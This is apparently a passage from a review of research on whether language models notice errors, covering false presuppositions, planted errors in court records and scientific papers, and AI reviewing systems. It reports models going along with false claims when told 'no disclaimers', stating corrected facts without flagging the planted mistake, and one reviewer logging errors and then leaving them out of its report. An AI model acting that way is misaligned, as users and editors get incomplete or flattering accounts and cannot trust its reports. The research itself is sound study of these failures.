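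Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku generally did worst at intermediate levels of damage and partly recovered when all the letters were separate. The other three model families tested did not show this pattern consistently. Tong and colleagues suggest that models can process text either as familiar words or as individual letters, and do badly when the text is an irregular mixture of the two. The dip largely disappeared in ordinary prose when they put spaces only after the first letter of words, which supports this explanation. Extra spaces between words had little effect. Tong and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

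Time pressure doesn't behave like this, since giving people less and less time shouldn't at some point make them more accurate again. The dip has more to do with how a model divides text into tokens than with how much work it does. People also often become more cautious when print is hard to read, as in the font experiment, but a model with its reasoning text switched off can't slow down.

### Does reasoning text help models find errors?

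Reasoning text is the closest counterpart to taking more time. Users can switch it off or limit it in many models, usually to save time or money, which puts the model under something like a deadline. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects error detection. They collected 3,595 step-by-step solutions that models had written to science and logic problems. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The tested models then had to identify that step or say that there was no error.

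The score combines two rates:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here, a is the share of faulty solutions in which the model correctly identifies the faulty step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A model that rejects every solution or accepts every solution scores zero. The table gives the scores out of 100, along with results on an older set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Science and logic, reasoning off | On | Mathematics, reasoning off | On |
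|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8 | 64.4 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 58.9 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.7 | 45.4 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 42.3 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5 | 39.8 | 59.3 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 32.5 | 54.1 | 73.6 |

Every model improved on average, but Gemini gained almost nothing, while GPT-5.5 gained nearly nine points in science and logic. Even that gain closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score. People who answered trick questions without a deadline or memory task avoided a similar share of their failures, though the two measures are too different to compare closely.

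The Qwen models gained much more from reasoning in mathematics, perhaps because writing out a calculation is a good way to check it. But on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 19.0 to 5.8 and also made two of the three larger Qwen models worse.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 objected to a sound step before the real error in 42% of the faulty solutions and missed the real error in 18%. With the Moses question, by contrast, people's usual mistake is to miss the error. Sun and colleagues don't give this breakdown with reasoning on, so it is unclear whether the higher score comes from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

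Other tests give mixed results. On the shorter stories with planted contradictions, o1 scored 71% with low reasoning effort, 70% with medium and 69% with high. The score of o3-mini rose from 55% to 63%, but the model became worse at identifying the contradictory sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 66% to 73%, still below the 76% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model without reasoning text. Sclar and colleagues noticed that models often settled on a supposed contradiction early and used the rest of their reasoning on it. With fragmented text, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 at every level of damage, but it didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most cases.

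In all these tests, the models were told what to look for. BullshitBench instead uses questions that sound reasonable but make no sense, and measures how often a model clearly objects. Arena reports that more reasoning did not reliably help, and that several model families objected less often with reasoning switched on. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of checking whether the question makes sense.

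This is plausible, and it would explain why reasoning helps more when the task is to find the error. But Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* points out that the scoring rewards a clear refusal to engage, so scores reflect both a model's ability to detect nonsense and its style of reply.

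## Is the error missed, or noticed and let pass?

Suppose Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is, and Mary knows that France has no king. She can tell him so, at the risk of embarrassing him, or she can say "65" and let him believe they agree. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses this example to discuss accommodation, in which a listener goes along with something the speaker takes for granted to keep the conversation going.

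Accommodation is usually harmless. Most listeners will accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" without asking whether the speaker owns a dog. They are less likely to accept "my penguin", an example from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025). Because people accommodate, someone who answers without objecting may still have noticed the error.

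A researcher can give a model the same faulty question in two separate conversations, asking it to answer the question in one and to judge whether the question is sound in the other. If the model objects only when judging, it had the knowledge to expose the error, but that doesn't show that it noticed the error while answering. The request to judge makes it acceptable to object, but it also prompts the model to look for a fault, which it may not have done while answering.

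### What happens when models judge the question first?

Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). About 100 students supplied science questions containing natural mistakes, such as contradictory figures, missing information or false premises. After filtering, the collection, FaultyScience, had 15,808 questions from eight disciplines. Two annotators checked each question, and both judged it unanswerable in only 2,610 cases. The test used 1,000 of these, 125 from each discipline.

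Each model received the questions with three different prompts. The first only asked for an answer. The second added a hint by asking the model to say what prevented a valid answer if it couldn't give one. The third asked whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and why. The table shows how often the models recognised the fault.

| Model | Answer, no hint | Answer, with hint | Judge the question |
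|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

In one question, a deck starts with 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and then returns 111. GPT-4 answered that 93 were left in the deck. When asked to judge the question, it pointed out that Jake couldn't have taken more cards than there were.

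Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of responses in which GPT-4 had found the fault only when judging. In about 35% of the pairs, it had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it had answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. One question stated that quenching is the same as tempering (they are different treatments of metal), then asked about enthalpy, and GPT-4 explained only enthalpy. People also tend to overlook errors that don't bear on their task. In another 12%, GPT-4 had given a helpful-looking answer to a muddled question.

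The gap between answering and judging is very large, but two features of the test probably exaggerate it. All the questions were faulty, so a model that always answered "yes, there is an issue" would have scored 100% on the judging task. The scoring of ordinary answers also seems to have been strict, since a model had to recognise the fault and not answer a corrected version of the question. By that standard, GPT-4's earlier reply that the Sagrada Família is in Barcelona and that Gaudí designed it would count as a failure.

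The lack of normal questions matters because, without them, a test can't show whether people who catch more distorted questions are better at spotting distortions or just more willing to call any question distorted. Students who only had to mark questions as distorted or normal caught more of the distorted ones than students who also had to answer, but they were no better at telling the two kinds apart.

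A further experiment suggests that the models really did know about the errors. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B only on its own judgments and answers, so that it would first decide whether to diagnose a question or answer it. Its success rate on ordinary requests rose from 10.8% to 67.8%. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult but sound science questions, hardly changed (34.2% before and 33.9% after), which suggests that it had not simply started objecting to everything. This check is only partial, though, because GPQA questions look quite different from the students' questions.

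Some of the errors that remained after training were silent repairs. Given gears that weighed −2 kg and −5 kg, a trained model solved the problem as if the weights were positive. Ahn and colleagues think that models have a strong prior that users make typing mistakes. This is close to rational inference, and here the repaired answer is probably what the user wanted.

### When do models reject a false assumption?

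Lachenmaier and colleagues measured knowledge more carefully, using the published positions of four German parties on 38 political claims. They asked each model whether it was true that a party favoured a policy and, in a separate question, that it did not. They then asked loaded questions built on the false version, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a national currency.

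GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but clearly rejected the false assumption in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded questions. It accepted the assumption in 41.4% and was vague in the rest. It rejected false assumptions more often when it had answered the matching direct questions correctly. When it consistently got them wrong, it accepted the assumption all three times in 85% of cases. When it answered all six correctly, it rejected the assumption all three times in 53% of cases. In the other 47%, it apparently had the knowledge but failed at least once to use or report it.

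The researchers suggest that models may be imitating the way people avoid contradicting each other. GPT-4o got 89.5% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". That fits their explanation, but a general habit of answering "yes", unrelated to avoiding contradiction, would produce the same difference.

Sieker and colleagues tested the same three models on false reports that a politician had taken part in another party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84.1% of them, Llama-3-8B 15.6% and Mistral-7B 2.4%. Mistral accepted almost everything, so the researchers looked for patterns only in the other two:

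| | GPT-4o rejected | Llama-3-8B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Likely activity, such as a speech | 73.7% | 11.4% |
| Unlikely activity, such as karaoke | 94.3% | 19.7% |
| Left-wing and centre-left parties | 69.7% | 11.9% |
| Left-wing and far-right parties | 91.4% | 17.3% |
| Plain question | 84.5% | 20.5% |
| Question containing "possibly" or similar | 82.8% | 9.4% |

The type of expression that carried the assumption (such as "resent", "stopped" or "after") had no consistent effect. Plausibility had an effect like that of impostor strength in people, since a false report is accepted more easily when it fits what the reader expects. But this experiment had no knowledge check, and a model can hardly have learned that a politician never gave a particular speech. It has to estimate how likely the speech was, so some acceptances may reflect uncertainty rather than a semantic illusion.

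Accuracy also depends on how strongly a question assumes the false claim. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested false claims in questions that assumed them at five levels of strength. From the weakest level to the strongest, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 15.5% with reasoning off, and from 78.8% to 29.6% with medium reasoning. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy with reasoning fell less, from 80.0% to 55.2%. Reasoning helped at every level but did not eliminate the decline.

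Ordinary task instructions can have a similar effect. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 requests containing a false claim. One request asked for the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. They tested each request alone and then with additions such as "I'm writing a paper", a word limit, or "no disclaimers needed". GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when the requests came alone, but it accepted 90% of those corrected claims in at least one of up to ten expanded versions. That second figure was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

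Because a single failure in ten tries counts, these rates are higher than a typical user would see. In a test of separate conditions, GPT-5.1 treated the false claim as fact in 30% of requests with all the additions and 0.7% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4% and none, respectively. Stating the user's background had almost no effect alone, while discouraging extra comments had the largest average effect of any single addition. A model that leaves out a correction after such an instruction may just be obeying it. Lack of space doesn't explain the results well, because Gemini 3 Flash accepted 29% of the claims with a 50-word limit, 40% with a 3,000-word limit and 15% with no limit.

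Even when a model objects, the reader may not realise it. *Pushback in a Haystack* found some form of objection in 65.3% of replies to requests for study materials or academic papers about a false statement. But most of these objections contained no explicit refutation, only phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, models mixed objection with agreement or praise. A study with 300 people found that readers could take such replies as neutral or even as agreement. Counting every hint of doubt as a detection will therefore give a much higher rate than counting only the replies from which the user learnt about the mistake.

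### Did the judges notice the planted error?

A model can also avoid repeating an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's arguments, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the record. The models could open all the files, and usually did, before writing a ruling that began with the history of the case.

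Of 3,832 rulings, only 111 (2.9%) repeated the planted error as fact. Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, produced 81 of these. But very few rulings openly corrected the error. When the prompt gave only the role and the task, 9% of rulings named the mistake and rejected it, while 86% stated the correct fact without mentioning that one side had got it wrong.

A second prompt listed a judge's duties, including fair procedure and attention to the evidence in the record. It did not tell the models to point out the lawyers' mistakes. Even so, open corrections rose to 25%, while the rate of adopted errors stayed at about 3%. The increase came from some models far more than others:

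| Model | Openly corrected, role and task only | Openly corrected, duties listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |

These results do not establish that the models noticed nearly every error and usually did not mention them, because a judge could copy the correct history from the record without comparing it with what the lawyers said. Xie and colleagues also caution that a model may have remembered the case instead of checking the record, since the cases are real and often well known. Using invented cases would remove that possibility. Showing that a model had made the comparison would require some trace of it, such as a mention in its reasoning text or an entry in a working log that it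 left out of the final report.

Open corrections are also hard to distinguish from silent statements of the truth. Another language model classified the rulings, and three people checked a sample of 100. One of them counted 76 as open corrections, and by that person's labels the list of duties made no difference. The majority's labels support the original result, with an increase of about 15 percentage points and even fewer adopted errors.

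### Do models register errors that they don't report?

People who fall for a semantic illusion tend to be a little less confident in their answers. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for similar signs in five fairly small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false presupposition. The scores below give the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1.

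| Signal | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question alone, without the model | 0.59 |
| Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.78 |

The models were roughly as confident when answering faulty questions as when answering sound ones, so they largely lacked the slight doubt seen in people. Their internal activity contained more information about the fault than their replies did, even when Wagner asked directly about the premise. But detecting faults from that activity scored 0.78, which is far from perfect. The same method scored 0.97 to 0.99 on another question set, SelfAware, but a classifier given only the words reached 0.87 there because the unanswerable questions were about different topics from the answerable ones.

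Internal signals seem much clearer for simple statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could separate true from false statements with over 95% accuracy using the internal signals of Llama 3 8B. The signals may be less clear for Reddit questions because their false presuppositions are often subtle and buried in longer text.

A classifier can also find information that the model never uses. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained one to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model's reasoning had led to a wrong answer. The title describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal an error without controlling what the model does about it. It is therefore generous to call such a signal "noticing", just as it would be generous to say that someone noticed an error because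 a brain scan showed a faint response to it.

Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that models detect the false claim but suppress the correction. They took 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model's internal representation of the claim was almost identical in the two conditions, and its surprisal at the claim's words was closely correlated between them (0.96 for a measure based on average surprisal).

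This evidence is weaker than it seems. In the examples given, most of the instructions come after the claim, and this kind of model processes each word using only the words before it, so those later instructions could not have changed how it processed the claim. The correlation also mostly shows that unusual sentences are unusual in both conditions. Showing that the model registered the error would require comparing the false claim with a true one, such as the Tesla request with 2012 in place of 2008.

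Their experiment with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, is more persuasive. They calculated the average difference between activity that led to corrections and activity that led to compliance, then added it to the model's activity during the task. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 58% of the claims it had previously accepted, compared with 21% when they just told it to check facts. In a smaller comparison, adding a random change of the same kind produced corrections only 10% of the time. So the model had access to the relevant knowledge during the task. However, steering may also have made the model more likely to object to true claims, which the main results don't measure. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 78% to 61%.

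### What does explicit checking cost?

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested several ways of making models check assumptions, including asking the model to look for false presuppositions before answering and having it list the assumptions and check each one. In nearly every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also made the models object to more true ones.

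The models struggled mainly with checking whether assumptions were true, rather than with finding them. Even when the researchers supplied the assumptions, the models rejected many true ones. The table shows how models performed without outside sources on questions about cancer and on simpler questions built from a database of facts. d′ is calculated from the two rates.

| Model and questions | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions rejected | d′ |
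|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, cancer | 93% | 67% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, cancer | 98% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cancer | 96% | 84% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, database | 92% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, database | 92% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, database | 92% | 74% | 0.8 |

All of these have excellent detection rates, but those rates don't show how often they object to sound questions. Wang and colleagues estimate, from a sample of 100, that about 13% of the questions people ask chatbots contain a false presupposition. If each question had one assumption, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning would catch 12 of the 13 false ones in every 100 questions. It would also object to about 23 of the 87 sound questions at its database rate, or nearly 60 at its cancer rate.

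At that share of faulty questions, simply answering gave the best overall score. But the scoring counts a missed false assumption and an unnecessary correction as equally bad. Someone with a dangerous belief about cancer treatment may be much better off with a checker that corrects too often, and such beliefs may be more common among people asking for medical advice.

Wagner found the same problem when he told a model to check premises. It challenged 57% of the sound questions. Using the internal signal to decide when to give that instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified, but this method requires access to the model's internal activity and labelled questions to train a classifier.

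Asking GPT-4 to judge the FaultyScience questions instead of answering them cut its failure rate from 65% to 12%, a drop of about four-fifths. Given the false alarms, that figure probably overstates how much of the apparent illusion is due to the task, because some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 objecting more readily, whether or not a question was faulty.

GPT-4o's results on German parties allow a more cautious estimate, because a model that always said "no" would get only half the direct questions right. GPT-4o failed to reject the false assumption clearly in 62% of its replies to loaded questions. It got 23.5% of the direct questions wrong, but if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about half its guesses would have been right, so it may have lacked the knowledge for about 47% of the facts. Even if it failed on the loaded questions every time it lacked the knowledge, this would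 account for only 47 of the 62 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the failures unexplained. If it never guessed, the unexplained share would be about three-fifths. So the way the questions were asked probably caused between a quarter and three-fifths of the failures, although we can't tell from these figures how many of the false assumptions GPT-4o had noticed.

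## How many planted errors do models catch when they review a document?

The false assumptions in the previous section were in questions only a sentence or two long, but an error in a scientific paper may be one wrong word among thousands. To measure how many such errors a reviewer catches, researchers introduce one error into a finished text, ask for a review, and check whether the review mentions the error.

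Researchers who plant errors in a paper know what those errors are, so they can measure what share of them a reviewer finds. They can't do this with an ordinary paper, because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Planting errors also partly rules out ignorance as the reason a reviewer missed one. If a paper's abstract gives 140 galaxies and the rest of the paper gives 14, the reviewer can spot the error from the paper alone. But if the changed sentence describes somebody else's paper, a reviewer who doesn't know that paper may be unable to tell that the sentence is wrong.

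### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones in one respect. The person who plants an error usually changes a single passage, so the rest of the text contradicts it. An author who miscalculates a figure may well copy it into the abstract, the table and the conclusion, which leaves the paper consistent. A reviewer then has to redo the calculation or know the correct figure from another source to catch the error.

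Other planted errors are hardly errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an astrophysics paper that used a "Schechter-like parametric model" from earlier work. The altered version leaves out "Schechter-like", which makes the sentence vaguer but still true, so a reviewer who lets it pass hasn't clearly missed anything.

Detection rates also depend on which model plants the errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o plant errors in answers to exam-style questions, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant the same kinds of error in answers to 200 of those questions. Automatic ratings of subtlety were almost the same for the two sets, yet all seven models that judged the answers did worse on Claude's errors, by 18 percentage points on average and by as much as 40 for invented facts. The ranking of the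 seven stayed much the same for most kinds of error. Detection rates are therefore safest to compare between reviewers who saw the same set of errors.

### How did twelve reviewing systems do on new papers?

Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 astrophysics papers that appeared online on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July. All were too recent to be in the models' training data. The researchers made four copies of each paper, left one unaltered, and planted four errors in each of the other three: one in a description of a cited paper, one in a number, one in an equation, and one general error, such as a typo or a contradiction between sections. This produced 180 errors in the machine-learning papers and 177 in the astrophysics papers, because one astrophysics paper had too few equations.

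Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. One subtle error changed the upper limit of a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one changed "4 minutes" to "6 minutes" in a sentence that also gave the original time as 13 hours and the speed-up as 200-fold. A blatant one turned 14 galaxies into 140.

A panel of three models decided whether each review had named each error. For one paper, one of the researchers judged the same 132 cases without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

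Three models each reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, did the same, but could also run calculations and fetch other papers. The table shows the percentage of errors each found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
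|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. It combines models from three companies and makes them run calculations and open cited papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service, found 40.7% in astrophysics, the only field where the researchers tested it. Two small open models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, found between 1% and 3%. OpenReviewer-8B did no better in machine learning, even though it had learnt from about 79,000 human reviews of papers in that field, so a model can apparently learn to write like a reviewer without learning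 to check for errors.

The gap of about 50 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini after the same one-sentence request is hard to interpret. A referee report isn't supposed to list every slip, so Gemini may have detected some errors but omitted them as too minor. The detailed instructions largely rule out that explanation, and although they more than tripled Gemini's detection rate, it remained well behind GPT-5.5.

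Records of the Claude Code runs in astrophysics show that the agent checked more when given detailed instructions. After the one-sentence request, it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did without any tools. This is quite close to what hurry does to a person, since the agent could have checked the paper but only read it quickly. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts over the 60 reviews, and its detection of wrong numbers rose from 42% to 91%. It still never opened a cited paper, and it found only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which always opens cited papers, found 47%.

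To test whether the instructions had simply made the models readier to object, the researchers had a panel decide which of each system's objections to the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. The resulting figure is a share of the objections, not of the sound passages, so it isn't a false alarm rate. For Claude Code in astrophysics, this share fell from 7.4% to 3.5% while detection doubled, so greater readiness to object can't be the whole explanation.

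A shorter, 471-word prompt that mainly named the four kinds of error to look for had a more mixed effect. In astrophysics, it raised detection for all three models, but 17% to 27% of their objections to unaltered papers were wrong, compared with 1% to 9% after the one-sentence request. Most of the extra mistakes were unfounded objections to equations. Warnings have a similar effect on people.

The unaltered papers contained natural errors too. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the panel judged only about three of the objections clearly wrong. If most of the others were justified, Skepthical finds many natural errors as well as planted ones. However, the panelists agreed only moderately on these judgments, and there is no way to know how many natural errors Skepthical missed.

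Most systems did better in machine learning than in astrophysics, and the largest gains were in citations. With detailed instructions, the three models found 17% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models know the machine-learning literature better and because general knowledge could expose more of the errors in that field. Their explanation seems right for citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning ones, but if Gemini's citation errors had simply been easier to find, Skepthical should have improved a lot too, and it rose only from 47% to 53%. Many of the misses in astrophysics therefore seem due to ignorance rather than semantic illusions.

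### Is a subtle error like a strong impostor?

Skepthical found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, as did GPT-5.5 and Claude Code when given detailed instructions. The two specialised open models found less than 5% of even the blatant errors. The next table gives the average percentage found by the other systems.

| Kind of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 8.7 | 13.1 | 24.3 |
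| Citations | Machine learning | 21.5 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 53.6 | 58.7 | 72.0 |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57.0 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Equations | Astrophysics | 47.3 | 40.4 | 59.3 |
| Equations | Machine learning | 54.8 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| General | Astrophysics | 53.5 | 41.0 | 69.3 |
| General | Machine learning | 71.1 | 45.2 | 80.7 |

The systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row. In astrophysics, though, a steady rise across the three levels was statistically reliable only for citations. In machine learning, it was reliable for all error types except general errors.

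This looks like the effect of impostor strength in people. Wrong numbers come closest to a fair comparison, because at every level the reviewer mostly has to compare one figure with another, and the levels differ in how far apart the figures are. Given the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 42% of the subtle wrong numbers and all of the blatant ones in astrophysics, and 47% and 100% in machine learning. Even here, a reviewer who sees 0.34 in one place and 0.35 in another may take the difference for rounding and not mention it, which nobody would do with 14 and 140.

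In equations, the levels of error differ in how much work they take to catch, as well as in how close they are to the correct version. A reviewer may have to redo the derivation to catch a wrong sign in a minor term. One blatant error added a mass to a quantity that has no units, which a physicist can see without calculating anything. Harder checks unsurprisingly fail more often, and this has little to do with the Moses illusion.

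The general errors don't fit the impostor pattern, because the systems found the subtle ones more often than the clear ones. The subtle errors were mostly cosmetic, such as "affect" in place of "effect", which should be a very good impostor because the two words sound and look almost identical. One of the clear errors changed "the duration of the expanding phase" to "the duration of the contracting phase". The altered sentence reads well. A reviewer can recognize a typo from its sentence alone, but can detect this error only by comparing the sentence with other passages.

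So only the numbers give much support to the idea that models have a counterpart of impostor strength. A better test would change the same figure in the same place by different amounts, say from 0.34 to 0.35, 0.5 or 34. It would also show the model the two conflicting sentences on their own. If the model flagged the conflict there but not in the full paper, the error would not be too hard for it to detect, so it must have either failed to compare the sentences in the paper or noticed the conflict without reporting it.

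### Does it matter where the contradicting evidence is?

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference, leaving the evidence against each error in the paper. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. Both can read figures as well as text, but are old by late-2026 standards. Together they found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when they were also told to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. Alharbi used that instruction only on altered papers, so the experiment didn't measure whether it also produced more false alarms.

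Detection rates varied widely by type of error. When the models saw only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the faulty statistical claims and Qwen found 28%. A typical one read "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", which contradicts itself because most fields call a result significant only if p is below 0.05. When a number in the abstract or introduction no longer matched the results, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the errors and Qwen found 1%. Neither model reported any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show accuracy improving.

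As with the typos, the models did best when the evidence was in the same sentence as the error. Distance can't be the only factor, because the newer systems found most of the blatant general errors, some of which were contradictions between the abstract and the body. Those contradictions may have been easier to catch because an abstract states a paper's main claims, and people also catch errors more often in a main clause than in a passing remark. Pixtral-Large's results need some caution because it also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them.

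Both models found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text. Pixtral-Large's overall detection rate fell from 18% to 14%, and Qwen's fell from 11% to 6%. Neither model reliably checked claims about a figure against the figure. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures, much as Gemini had invented absurd phrases in papers that it probably never received.

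Alharbi also tested whether the authors' reputation affects how carefully a model reads. Some copies of each paper named highly ranked universities, others named small institutions that didn't exist, and others had no names. Detection and the scores that the models gave the papers hardly differed between these versions. The models found so few errors overall that detection had little room to fall, so this is weak evidence of fair reading. They also gave nearly every paper about the same score. From the text alone, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, while human reviewers had given the clear rejections 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8.

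### Can a reviewer note an error and then leave it out?

Nobody could tell whether the judges in the Supreme Court study had noticed the errors they didn't mention. A system that writes notes as it reads leaves better evidence of what it noticed. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to read a paper section by section while keeping a log. The log contains open questions, other notes and the paper's claims, each of which the model marks as supported, weak, invalid or still to verify. The model consults the log to decide what to read next, and every strength or weakness in its final review must cite a log entry.

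They tested it on 115 papers from a collection by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych, who had broken the logic of each paper in one place by altering a result, a finding or a conclusion. An error counted as detected only if the final review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses.

| System | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
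| TreeReview | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

ProReviewer has 8 billion parameters, while AI-Scientist-v2, TreeReview and AgentReview ran on a model with 397 billion. The comparison covered only 115 papers, so ProReviewer's six-point lead over AI-Scientist-v2 could be due to chance, but its lead over DeepReview and CycleReviewer could not. Those two had the same training papers and underlying model, but differed in how they were trained and how they worked.

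Fang and colleagues then looked at the errors that ProReviewer had failed to report. In most cases, it had overlooked an inconsistency between numbers or reasoned wrongly about cause and effect. But it had found some of the errors and recorded them in the log, then left them out of the review. These omissions are not semantic illusions, and they are much easier to deal with than the other misses because an editor can read the log.

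Log entries can also be wrong. Two people checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews of other papers. The log supported nearly all of the points, but 13% of the log entries behind them misrepresented the paper, often because the model had read a number from the wrong row or column of a complicated table. An error that appears in the log may therefore come from the model rather than the paper.

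When Skepthical's citation and number checks missed an error, the main reason was that the system had never picked the faulty statement for checking. Its first pass checks at most ten statements about cited papers, and it fetches the cited paper for each. It checks the statements it picks thoroughly but leaves most of the text without a close check.

### Can a judge be right without seeing the error?

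Many people use models to choose between two answers rather than to do a full review. A model that misses an error in one answer can still choose correctly, because guessing would be right half the time. Li and colleagues therefore checked seven models' reasons as well as their choices. Each of 2,092 questions had a sound answer and one with a planted error, such as an invented fact, reversed logic or an exaggerated claim. The models had to say which answer was better and explain why in a few sentences.

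The researchers took 100 correct choices from each model and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide whether the explanation for each choice identified the planted error. It found that 622 of the 700 explanations did. A person then read the other 78 and accepted ten. The remaining 68, just under 10% of the total, contained only general praise of the better answer or an objection to something other than the planted error.

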